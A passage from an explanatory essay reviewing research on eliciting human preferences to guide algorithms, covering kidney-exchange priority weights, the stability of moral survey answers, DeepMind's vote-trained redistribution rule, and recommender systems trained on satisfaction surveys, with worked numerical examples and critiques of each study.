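The researchers used the weights only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants the pool allows, ignoring the profiles. It then picks, from the solutions with that number, the one whose recipients have the highest total weight. They chose this design because the survey had no question about whether to save, say, two patients of one kind or three of another.

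The first stage matters a great deal because the top fitted weight, 1.000, is larger than the other seven combined (0.483). Without that stage, an optimiser using the fitted weights would save one healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks rather than seven other patients, one of each remaining profile, while an optimiser using the evenly spaced weights would save the seven.

Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. The standard and prioritised algorithms each matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. The standard algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the prioritised one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of this difference occurred among pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, who are the hardest to match. Other pairs usually had enough compatible partners that priority made little difference.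 A 70-year-old heavy drinker could therefore lose a lot or almost nothing depending on blood type, which the survey respondents never saw.

When the researchers replaced the fitted weights with the evenly spaced ones, the match rates hardly changed because the weights only break ties. Suppose two patients with blood type B both have type A donors, and the pool contains one type A patient with a type B donor. Only one of the two type B patients can trade, and the one with the higher weight is chosen, whether the gap is 0.9 or 0.001. The differences between the evenly spaced weights also matter more than their size suggests. All the tied solutions contain the same number of patients, so subtracting 0.993 from every weight doesn't change which solution wins, and the resulting weights are equivalent to a scale from 7 points down to 0.

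The sizes of the weights can matter when tied solutions differ by two or more patients. If the algorithm can save either the top and bottom profiles in the table or the second and third, the fitted weights favour the top and bottom pair by 1.003 to 0.339, but evenly spaced weights favour the other pair by 1.997 to 1.993. Such conflicts were evidently too rare in the simulations, or too evenly balanced, to affect the overall rates much.

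### What a single set of weights hid

Most respondents preferred the top profile to every other, but some did not, and an algorithm with a single set of weights always decides against them. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) reanalysed the same answers with a model that gives each person their own weights for age, drinking and cancer, and estimates how those weights are distributed across the population. Whenever a new pair enters the exchange, the algorithm draws one set of weights at random from this distribution, to represent a random member of the public rather than the donor. It uses these weights to value the patients who could receive the kidney from that pair's donor.

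Over 50 simulated runs, the overall match rate stayed at about 62 per cent, but priority was less extreme with random draws than with a single set of weights. With the single set, patients with the top profile almost always got a match. With random draws, each profile's match rate was between its rates under the single-weight and unweighted algorithms.

Freedman also measured how high each recipient stood in the ranking drawn for that donation, from 1 (best) to 8. The median across runs was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with a single set of weights and 4.06 with none. This is weaker evidence for the new algorithm than it seems, because the algorithm maximises the same randomly drawn preferences used to score it. It would probably have scored best even if the estimated distribution had been wrong. The method does give minority views some influence, but it makes a patient's priority partly a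 matter of luck. That drawback is fairly small here, since an unweighted algorithm breaks the same ties arbitrarily.

### The same question on another day

Both methods assume that a respondent would give the same answers next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) by questioning people in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six comparisons that appeared every time with the patients and attributes in a different order. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

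On comparisons where nearly everyone agreed about who should get the kidney, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time. On the three comparisons that divided people in the second study, they did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time. This measure cannot fall below 50 per cent, because a person's usual answer is the one they gave more often. Allowing for the spread between people, these lower figures imply that two answers from the same person to the same divisive question disagree roughly one time in five. Only five of the 52 participants answered consistently on all six comparisons.

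Haste doesn't seem to explain people's unusual answers, since on the divisive comparisons they took longer over these than over their usual ones. Their answers also varied most when the weights fitted to them scored the two patients similarly. This is a problem for survey designers, because close comparisons reveal the most about where someone's preference switches from one patient to the other. Active learning, which picks each new question for how much it should reveal, can reduce the number of questions needed, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that its usefulness depends on how variable people's answers are.

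Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions from two models of the same person matched about 80 per cent of the time. For a simulated person who always followed a fixed rule, the figure was about 88 per cent, so fitting each model to so few answers explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. Predictions from models of two different people matched about 74 per cent of the time, so respondents seem to resemble themselves only slightly more than strangers. The real gap is probably larger, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so contained less fitting error.

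For a tool that imitates one doctor, this means that the objective depends partly on the day of the survey. An objective pooled from many people's answers is less affected. Suppose 70 per cent of people really prefer patient x to patient y, and everyone randomly gives the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time. About 64 per cent of the survey answers will then favour x. The ratio of the fitted weights shrinks from 2.3 to 1.8, but x still comes first. A tie-breaker that relies mainly on the order can still work, but a reward that trades patients off against something else would get the size of that trade-off wrong.

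### Simple models and complicated reasons

People may also reason in ways that a weighted sum cannot represent. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others let one attribute change the importance of another, for example by counting dependents only if the patient was young enough to have small children. Four participants changed their minds during the interview.

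The interviewees also interpreted the same attributes differently. Some took years on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of suffering, and others as a place in a queue that the hospital must respect to be fair. Some saw heavy drinking as a sign that a patient might not look after the new kidney, and others as a reason to hold the patient responsible for the illness. Two people can therefore give drinks per day the same weight but disagree about a patient who has completed treatment for alcoholism. The person worried about the new kidney may stop counting the past drinking, while the person concerned with responsibility may still count it.

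Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can represent some of this reasoning. It transforms each attribute, for instance by treating one dependent and three as equal, then adds up the results. It predicted 90 per cent of real choices in each of two sets of respondents. A standard logistic model, which uses a plain weighted sum, predicted 90 per cent in the first set and 89 per cent in the second.

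The extra detail therefore barely improved accuracy on the real answers, but it did reveal more about how people decided. In the new model of one respondent, life gained from the transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependents, a pattern the logistic model missed. Cousins and colleagues argue that this matters where there is no correct answer to check against, because people can only validate such a model by inspecting its reasoning. Their case would be stronger if they had asked respondents whether the fitted models described how they decided, which they leave to future work. A simple model is probably good enough for breaking ties between ordinary patients. It is riskier for unusual patients, such as a parent of six, because a weighted sum may favour them far more than people would.

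Language models do not easily solve the problem. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that several prominent models departed starkly from human priorities. Unlike people, the models also rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. Additional training on a small number of examples often reduced both differences.

### What averaging leaves in

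Random errors in individual answers largely cancel out when a survey has enough respondents, so they matter little, as the example with 70 and 64 per cent shows. Keswani and colleagues go too far when they say that aggregated preferences cannot represent a population if the individual models are inaccurate, since inaccuracies in opposite directions can offset each other.

Surveying more people does not correct errors that respondents share. Nobody told the 289 respondents the prognosis for skin cancer in remission, and Freedman and colleagues say that people making such judgements should be able to get expert advice on it. If most respondents thought the condition far more dangerous than it is, the weights for patients with cancer would be too low.

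Using only the order of the scores would not solve this problem. In the table, a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission scores 0.036, below the 0.070 of a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks. Without the cancer, the 30-year-old scores 0.103 and ranks above the 70-year-old. If the cancer hardly affects life expectancy, better-informed respondents might well have reversed the first ranking, and the algorithm would be breaking some ties in favour of the wrong patient by the respondents' own standards. Stating the prognosis in the survey would do more to fix this than adding respondents.

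## A redistribution rule trained to win votes

Letting people live under a rule for a while is one way to inform them before asking what they want. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), based mainly at the AI company DeepMind, did this in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, using a small economy that people played for money. Groups of four played under two rules for sharing the proceeds of a joint investment, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers had trained one of the rules by reinforcement learning, with votes as the reward.

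### One round of the game

Each of the four players receives an endowment of coins at the start of every round. One, the *head* player, gets 10, and the three *tail* players each get the same amount, usually less than 10. The roles are assigned at random. Players then privately choose how many coins to put into a common fund, and keep the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule divides it among the four.

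Suppose the head player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and three tail players with 4 coins each put in 4, 2 and 0. The 11 coins in the fund grow to 17.6. Koster and colleagues took three rules from political philosophy, which would divide the fund like this:

| Player | Endowment | Puts in | Strict egalitarian: equal shares | Libertarian: by coins put in | Liberal egalitarian: by fraction of endowment put in |
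|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 10 | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Tail 1 | 4 | 4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| Tail 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Tail 3 | 4 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |

Players also keep any coins they don't contribute. Under equal shares, Tail 3 finishes the round with 8.4 coins after contributing nothing, while Tail 1 finishes with 4.4 after contributing everything. This rule rewards free riding, and in an experiment with 756 players, contributions under it fell over the ten rounds of a game.

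The libertarian rule removes the temptation but leaves the head player with 13 coins and Tail 1 with 6.4. The liberal egalitarian rule leaves Tail 1 with more, but the head player finishes with 9.4, less than the 10 she would have had by keeping everything. In the experiment, tail players under this rule quickly learned to give more, but head players facing poorer tail players did not, which kept the fund small. Because tail players have most of the votes, a popular rule has to please them without discouraging the head player from contributing her large share of the money.

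### Training on imitation players

Reinforcement learning needs millions of games, far more than people could play. Koster and colleagues therefore collected data from roughly 4,000 people in pilot games and used it to build virtual players. These were small neural networks that predicted how many coins a person would contribute next, given what everyone had received, contributed and got back so far.

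The virtual players also had to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout from the fund divided by their endowment. The researchers added up this ratio over a game's ten rounds and used 1.4 times the total as each rule's score in a Bradley-Terry model. A virtual player whose payouts under rule A total one endowment more than under rule B therefore votes for A about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers set the 1.4 by hand and report that a wide range of values produced similar results.

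The redistribution policy was another neural network. Each round, it took the four players' endowments and contributions as input and gave each player a share of the fund. The researchers gave it no memory of earlier rounds, partly to keep the result easy to describe.

At each training step, the virtual players played 512 games under this policy and 512 under a rival rule, then voted. The reward was the policy's expected number of votes out of four, and training adjusted the policy 10,000 times to raise it. The rival was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among mixtures of the three rules. The tournament produced no majority cycles, so one opponent was clearly the strongest. The researchers then tested trained rules on new people, added those games to their data and trained again before choosing a final version.

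### The rule and its rivals

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the final version pays people roughly by the fraction of their endowment they put in, which offsets unequal starting wealth. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half of their endowment, so free riders get much less than under the liberal egalitarian rule. If Tail 2 had put in 1 coin instead of 2, the liberal egalitarian rule would still have paid her 2.3 coins, while the trained rule would have paid her almost nothing.

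For the tests, new participants from the United Kingdom and the United States played ten practice rounds with equal shares and ten rounds under each of two rules, then voted between the two. The three main experiments had 4,776 participants, including the 756 already mentioned. A smaller fourth experiment used human referees.

| Rival | Votes for the trained rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66.2% |
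| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on "rational" virtual players | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 players recruited | 62.4% |

The narrowest win was probably slightly narrower than this. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), lists the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule by starting wealth, and these total 951 of 1,768, or 53.8 per cent.

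The human referees were 61 former players who divided the fund themselves and earned £2 for each vote they won. They responded less to contributions than the trained rule did, and gave too little to tail players who had contributed a lot. Koster and colleagues consider them a strong comparison because people have a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. But the referees had practised on only three full games and a short one, while the trained rule had learned from about five million. They also played only in groups where the head player had 10 coins and the others had 4. In that setting, the trained rule won only 51.8 per cent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is also a human idea. The comparison with the referees is therefore better evidence about briefly trained amateurs than about the best rules people can design.

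### Voting after playing

Players in this game knew much more about what they were choosing than respondents in the driving and kidney surveys. They had experienced the indirect effects of each rule, such as a rich player who stops contributing. Their own money was at stake, so the rule they voted for was less likely to differ from what they would choose for themselves, as it does when people approve of a self-sacrificing car but would not buy one. The researchers also tested the collective choice by having new people vote on the trained rule, which was not possible with the Moral Machine data.

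Because the rule was trained to win votes, nobody had to decide in advance how much total wealth to give up for a given reduction in inequality. The review *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which researchers did make that choice. They had the AI Economist, a simulated tax planner, maximise productivity multiplied by equality, with artificial citizens who pursued their own gain. It set tax rates above 50 per cent for everybody and up to 80 per cent for low earners, which Tacchetti and colleagues doubt any electorate would accept.

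Democratic AI still relied on some hand-made choices, since the researchers wrote the voting formula. The formula divides each player's payout by their endowment, so one extra coin sways a virtual tail player with 4 coins two and a half times as much as a head player with 10. This works like a weight in favour of the poor. The researchers based it on how people had voted in the pilot games, which is a better reason than their own taste, but voting behaviour doesn't show that the weight is fair.

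### Three votes against one

A vote records which game a player preferred, but not by how much. Suppose that under one rule the head player receives 100 coins in total and three tail players receive 60 each, while under another the head player receives 50 and the tail players receive 62 each. If everyone votes for the rule that pays them more, the second rule wins by three to one, although it gives each tail player only 2 more coins and the head player 50 fewer.

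The virtual voters are a little more sensitive to the size of a gain, because a small one leaves their votes close to a coin toss. If the tail players have endowments of 4 coins each and gain 2 coins each under the second rule, each has a 67 per cent chance of voting for it, and the expected result is a tie. If they gain 4 coins each instead, the second rule's expected share rises to 2.4 of the four votes. It could then take another 40 coins from the head player without losing any votes, because her vote is already lost.

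Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They argue that this is less of a problem in their game because, as in real income distributions, the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. For other uses, they suggest adding terms to the objective that protect minorities, much as laws do. The first argument is fair, but it doesn't cover a minority that is also poor. The suggested protections could work, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how strongly, and the vote was meant to spare researchers such decisions.

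The test against the "rational" rule shows that the head player was protected because the others needed her money. To train that rule, the researchers replaced the imitation players with simulated ones that learned to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule paid mostly the tail players and neglected the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, everyone was worse off, and most people voted for the original rule. A minority that had nothing the majority needed would not be protected in this way.

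In the final four rounds, a group's chance of playing under each rule equalled that rule's share of the group's votes. A lone dissenter therefore had a one in four chance of getting her way, whereas majority rule would have given her none. This works much like the random draws in the kidney exchange, and it removed any reason to vote strategically. A real tax system could hardly be chosen by lot every year, so an outvoted group would usually have to accept the result.

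### Votes without reasons

After voting, players answered seven questions about the two rules. Koster and colleagues report that players' answers about which rule would make them better off predicted their votes best, by a wide margin. Answers about fairness and about everyone doing better also predicted votes. The vote therefore mixes a social expectation with a wish about one's own income, and the training could not separate the two.

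The rule also doesn't account for why someone contributes little. In the game, a player who keeps her coins is a free rider, because coins have no use except as winnings. Outside the game, she might need the money for medicine, and a rule that withholds her share would punish her for buying it. The endowments were also assigned by luck. People might have voted for less redistribution if they had worked for their 10 coins, or thought somebody else had.

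In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling this democratic. They argue that democracy also needs political leadership, organisations through which groups make themselves heard, and deliberation, in which people change their minds on hearing better arguments. A method that collects and adds up preferences leaves no room for these. They are right about the word "democratic", but their criticism is weaker against the method itself, since Koster and colleagues explicitly reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide whether to adopt any rule. Deliberation still matters for the objective, because players tried both rules but the game had no stage at which a head player could explain why she had stopped contributing.

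Three years later, Tacchetti and colleagues largely conceded the point, citing Sætra and colleagues and agreeing that training on votes gives only a limited version of democracy. They hope language technology will help people reach agreement by talking as well as by voting.

Koster and colleagues caution that players learned the rules by playing, and might have voted differently if somebody had explained the rules in words. They add that players didn't know which referees were human, and might have preferred a human simply for being one.

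### Where the simulated voters went wrong

The preprint also gives the vote shares that the simulation predicted. These are the figures for the trained rule against the liberal egalitarian one:

| Endowments | Virtual players | Real players |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

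The simulation predicted a narrow win everywhere, but real players had stronger and more varied views. Some of the variation is noise, since each percentage comes from fewer than a hundred groups, and people in the same group had played the same games. The gap in the bottom row is harder to attribute to noise. When everybody starts with 10 coins, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical, so the libertarian contest is a second measurement of the same comparison. The trained rule won 59.9 per cent of the votes in that contest and 319 of 504 votes, or 63.3 per cent, across the two contests combined, while the simulation predicted about 52 per cent.

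In the most unequal groups the error was in the opposite direction, and the trained rule lost. Koster and colleagues combine these groups with the next most unequal ones, which gives 47.4 per cent, and conclude that there was no reliable difference. Their test was one-tailed, so it could detect a preference for the trained rule but not for its rival.

The voting formula counts payouts but ignores the coins players keep. Someone who puts in 10 coins and gets 10 back is as well off as someone who keeps all 10, but the formula scores the first as a full endowment and the second as zero. This inflates the virtual vote for rules that push people to contribute. It may partly explain why the trained rule is so harsh on free riders, which Koster and colleagues interpret as a human preference for sanctions. The vote between the trained rule and the liberal egalitarian rule is the closest test of that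 preference, because the two differ mainly in harshness. The result supports their interpretation when players start with equal wealth, but only weakly or not at all when starting wealth is very unequal.

### From votes to earnings

The same group soon replaced the hand-written voting formula with a model learned from people's votes. In *HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), people played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred. The games differed only because people happened to behave differently, but that was enough for the model to learn what voters liked. The model could use all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts. The researchers then trained the rule in contests against copies of itself, and repeated the whole cycle seven times with 1,656 participants in total. New players preferred the final rule to a strong rival that had not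 been used in training.

In a later study, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) dropped votes from the objective. Each round, a planner hands out units from a common pool of up to 200 to four players. They keep as many as they like and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. The game ends if the pool is empty. The researchers trained the planner to maximise the total amount that players kept over the whole game.

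In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played under the trained planner or one of three hand-written rules. Giving every player the same amount usually emptied the pool. Giving each player units in proportion to what they had last returned kept some games going, but permanently shut out anyone who returned nothing. Under the trained planner, players kept about 150 per cent more than under the proportional rule, and the amounts they kept were more equal. The planner cut off players who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, then tempted them back with a generous offer. It also gave out more, and more equally, when the pool was full.

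The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied this last behavior. It hands out units almost entirely in proportion to past returns until the pool is nearly full, and then switches to equal shares. The equal portion of the allocation rises from about a tenth at 180 units to all of it at 200. In one experiment, players kept about as much under this rule as under the trained planner. In the next, a retrained planner did somewhat better, but players still clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and wanted to play under it again.

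A planner that maximised players' earnings lost to a simple rule that paid slightly less, so earnings were an imperfect proxy for what players wanted. They may have preferred the simple rule because it left earnings more equal, but they may also have liked it because they understood it, since the researchers had explained it to them in at least one of the two experiments.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) continues the work on learned planners by studying the same problem on a network, where each member is also a local pool and resources pass between neighbours. Here too, researchers chose the goals, which were cooperation and a lasting resource.

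The approach appears not to have been used outside the laboratory. Tacchetti and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, say the field is largely at the proof-of-concept stage and its rules are not ready for real use, especially in wealth redistribution or public health. One obstacle is that citizens would know their behaviour was training the rule. A rich taxpayer could contribute less during the trial period so that the simulated rich seem easily deterred, and the rule later treats the rich more gently. Tacchetti and colleagues say that neither the training nor the finished rule is guaranteed to withstand such manipulation.

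## Video recommenders rewarded by satisfaction surveys

Redistribution rules trained on votes have been used only in laboratory experiments, but survey answers already influence what people see on large platforms. A recommender system chooses which videos or posts to show each user. Most learn from clicks, watch time and other behaviour. This data is plentiful but can mislead, since people sometimes watch a video to the end and wish they hadn't. Some platforms therefore also ask users how satisfied they were and train the recommender on the answers.

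Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues described a Google system of this kind in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2021), and published an updated version in 2025 as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*. They analysed more than two million ratings, from 1 to 5, that users had given to items such as videos. People typically finished more of the items they rated highly, but people who had finished the same fraction of an item often gave very different ratings, so watch time was a poor substitute for asking users how satisfied they were.

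The platform asked users about an item from their recent history, and about 2 per cent responded. It also couldn't ask about every item without annoying people, so only one in thousands of its records of user behaviour had a rating.

### Predicting the missing ratings

With so few ratings, a reward that combined engagement with only the actual ratings would consist almost entirely of engagement. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict how each user would have rated each item, a technique called *imputation*. The network was trained on the real answers, with 4 and 5 stars counted as satisfied and anything lower as unsatisfied, and it output the probability that the user was satisfied.

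Most of the real answers were favourable, so a network could score well by predicting that every answer would be. To prevent this, the researchers gave unsatisfied answers extra weight in training and got the best results at three or five times the normal weight. They then rescaled the predictions to match the actual proportion of satisfied answers.

On data held back from training, an item's identity predicted a user's rating better than the time the user had spent on it. The user's history and context, with no information about the item, predicted ratings as well as all the item's features together, perhaps partly because some people rate almost everything generously. Combining the user and item information gave the best predictions.

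### The reward and REINFORCE

The recommender's policy is a network that gives every available item a probability, based on the user's history and on context such as the time of day. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that makes past recommendations more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. It adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction

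$$\sum_t R_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here s_t is the user's state at step t, a_t is the item recommended, and R_t is the discounted sum of rewards from that step on. The term after R_t is the direction that makes the recommendation more probable. If one recommendation led to a return of 9 and another to a return of 1, the first gets nine times the weight. Since the probabilities must add up to one, items with low returns tend to become less probable. The training data came from older versions of the recommender, so the researchers also multiplied each term by the new policy's probability of making that recommendation divided by the old policy's.

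The reward for an item combines its engagement reward e with the predicted probability p that the user was satisfied:

$$r = \begin{cases} e \times p & \text{if } p > 0.75 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose engagement is measured in minutes watched. Ten minutes on a video with p = 0.9 earn 9 points, while twenty minutes on one with p = 0.7 earn nothing. Without the threshold, the second video would earn 14 points and beat the first. The researchers tried multiplying without the threshold and found that it reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement.

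Watch time still dominates above the threshold. Thirty minutes at p = 0.76 earn 22.8 points, more than twice as many as the ten minutes that the user was more likely to enjoy. The researchers, not the users, set this rate of exchange by choosing to multiply watch time by p. They also tuned the threshold to the distribution of survey answers and predictions.

The threshold also affects users differently depending on how they use the rating scale. If a user rarely gives more than 3 stars, her predicted probability may never reach 0.75. In that case, no video the system shows her earns a reward, so the policy can't learn what she would like from her visits.

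### A month of live testing

Christakopoulou and colleagues compared this reward with an engagement-only reward by randomly assigning users to one or the other for over a month. The policy was one of several sources of candidate items, and a separate ranking model made the final selection, which limited how much a better reward could achieve.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Satisfied engagement | +0.23% |
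| Unsatisfying engagement | −0.93% |
| 5-star survey answers | +0.48% |
| 1-star and 2-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals of items | −3.03% |

The two engagement measures rely on another model that predicts survey answers. This model uses different features from the one in the reward, but if dissatisfied people rarely answer surveys, both models will probably overestimate satisfaction. The likes, dislikes and dismissals are better evidence, because the researchers didn't use them to predict satisfaction. Likes rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, so the new reward probably improved people's experience a little.

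### The people who don't answer

The low response rate is a problem mainly because the 2 per cent who answered were not typical. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020) that the response rate rose with the satisfaction score. Whatever makes people enjoy a video also seems to make them more willing to answer a question about it.

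Their correction, *inverse-propensity weighting*, gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who rarely respond. A second network uses the user, item and context to predict the probability of a response. When the satisfaction model is trained, the error on each answer counts in proportion to 1 divided by that probability. In an invented example, a platform sends 20,000 surveys about one video, half to fans of its creator and half to casual viewers. 90 per cent of the fans and 50 per cent of the casual viewers are actually satisfied, or 70 per cent overall.

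| Viewers | Surveys | Response rate | Answers | Satisfied answers | Weight of each answer | Weighted satisfied answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 10,000 | 3% | 300 | 270 | 33.3 | 9,000 |
| Casual viewers | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

Without weights, 320 of the 400 answers are favourable, or 80 per cent. With weights, the estimate is 14,000 out of 20,000, or 70 per cent, which is correct. Google's later reward has a threshold of 0.75, which 80 per cent would exceed and 70 per cent would not.

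The weights help when answers are scarce, because the network will then tend to fit the 300 fans better than the 100 casual viewers. With enough answers, a network that can distinguish the two groups could in principle learn the 90 and 50 per cent separately and would not need the weights.

Weighting cannot correct for differences that the platform doesn't observe. Suppose that satisfied casual viewers respond 1.5 per cent of the time and dissatisfied ones 0.5 per cent. The platform still gets 100 answers from casual viewers, and their response rate is still 1 per cent, but 75 of the answers are now favourable. The weighted estimate rises to 82.5 per cent, and the platform cannot detect the error from its data. Christakopoulou and colleagues say the estimate becomes unbiased when the predicted response probabilities are accurate. Here they are accurate for each group, but the estimate is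 still wrong because satisfied casual viewers are more likely to respond than dissatisfied ones.

Very large weights can also let a few odd answers distort the whole model. If a group responds to one in a thousand surveys, each of its answers counts a thousand times. The researchers therefore capped the weights, which made the model more stable but added some bias.

In their tests, the weighted model made smaller errors when a response was unlikely and did no worse elsewhere. On live traffic, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among users with the lowest response rates and rose slightly among those with the highest. The error test could use only answered surveys, so it cannot show whether the model is right about people who don't answer. A platform could check this by paying a small random sample of users to answer every survey and comparing their answers with the predictions.

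### Kuaishou's one-tap question

Answers are even scarcer at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EASQ, a system the company has put into production. A line at the bottom of the screen asks, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and the user can tap *satisfied*, *dissatisfied* or *uncertain*. The question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and fewer than 2 per cent of users answer, so Kuaishou gets at most about one answer per 10,000 views.

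The survey question appears only after a user has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that she has seen enough to judge. Users who swipe away a one-minute video after three seconds are therefore not asked about it, although they are probably among the least satisfied.

Questionnaire answers are so few that ordinary training on behavioural data would quickly overwhelm their influence. Li and colleagues therefore gave them their own parameters in a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) module, a pair of small matrices whose output is added to that of the main network. One set of networks uses the sum to rank videos by expected behaviour, and another uses it to predict which videos would get better questionnaire answers. Behavioural data cannot change the LoRA module, and training the questionnaire networks cannot change the main network, but each set of networks can use what was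 learned from the other's training data.

To carry users' answers over into the actual ranking, EASQ uses *direct preference optimisation*, a method from language-model training that learns from pairs of options without fitting a separate reward model. For a video x⁺ with a better answer than x⁻, the loss to minimise is

$$-\log \sigma\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\pi(x^+)}{\pi(x^-)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^-)}\right]\right)$$

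where σ is the logistic function, π is the main model's score and π_ref is the score from a reference model. The reference is normally a frozen earlier model. EASQ uses the questionnaire networks instead, which keep learning from new answers.

If the questionnaire networks score x⁺ four times as high as x⁻ and the main model scores them equally, the loss is 0.76. It falls to 0.69 when the main model also reaches a ratio of four, and to 0.63 at a ratio of sixteen. Minimising this loss therefore pushes the main model to prefer x⁺ more strongly than the questionnaire networks do, and the loss on behavioural data has to limit that push.

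The total objective adds up the behavioural loss, the questionnaire loss and this third loss, with a weight on each of the last two. These weights help determine how much users' answers count relative to their behaviour, and the researchers set them by testing. Raising the weight on the third loss improved ranking up to a point, then made it worse.

In tests on past questionnaire answers, EASQ placed a preferred video first 47.7 per cent of the time in one part of the app and 51.1 per cent in another. An earlier questionnaire-based method, SAQRec, managed 46.9 and 48.1 per cent. A week-long live comparison with the existing system on 5.1 per cent of traffic gave these results:

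| Measure | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

Li and colleagues interpret the gains as sustained value for users, but a week is too short to show this. Since watch time and satisfaction rose together, the test also doesn't show what EASQ would do if they conflicted. Kuaishou could find out by checking whether EASQ recommends fewer of the videos that people watch for a long time and then mark as unsatisfactory.

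### One robot, three rewards

*What you reward is what you learn* (Song, Okafuji and colleagues, 2026) shows more directly how the choice of measure affects what a system learns. The researchers installed a talking robot in a Japanese shopping centre to give visitors directions. It had six styles, since it could speak slowly, normally or fast and give concise or detailed answers. The researchers ran the same learning algorithm under three definitions of success, for 480 conversations each.

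The algorithm, *Thompson sampling*, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each style, based on that style's record so far. Before each conversation, it draws one value at random from each range and picks the style with the highest draw. Styles with little data have wide ranges, so the algorithm still picks them occasionally.

| Definition of success | Most used style | Style with the highest success rate |
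|---|---|---|
| Visitor rates the conversation 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal, detailed (50.0% of conversations) | Normal, concise (63.3%) |
| Conversation ends with a goodbye or thanks | Normal, concise (30.8%) | Normal, concise (39.2%) |
| Robot and visitor each speak at least twice | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

The contrast is clearest for fast, detailed speech, which succeeded in 70 of 117 conversations when the aim was to keep people talking, but in none of 8 when the aim was a proper ending. A robot rewarded for longer conversations would therefore adopt a style that rewarding proper endings almost eliminated.

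The other differences are less certain. When the aim was to keep people talking, slow, concise speech succeeded 59.6 per cent of the time, about as often as the fast, detailed style. Song and colleagues ran each reward only once, so a second run under the same reward might have favoured a different style by chance. They also tested the rewards on different floors or at different times, with different visitors.

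Even the reward based on visitors' own ratings involved the researchers' judgment. People had rated robots generously in earlier studies, so Song and colleagues counted only ratings of 6 and 7 as success. This separates good conversations from average ones, but it treats a 5 from a fairly pleased visitor the same as a 1.

### A satisfied user and a divided public

A satisfaction rating concerns the user's own service, which can be quite different from what people expect of feeds in general. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied both in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants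 said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

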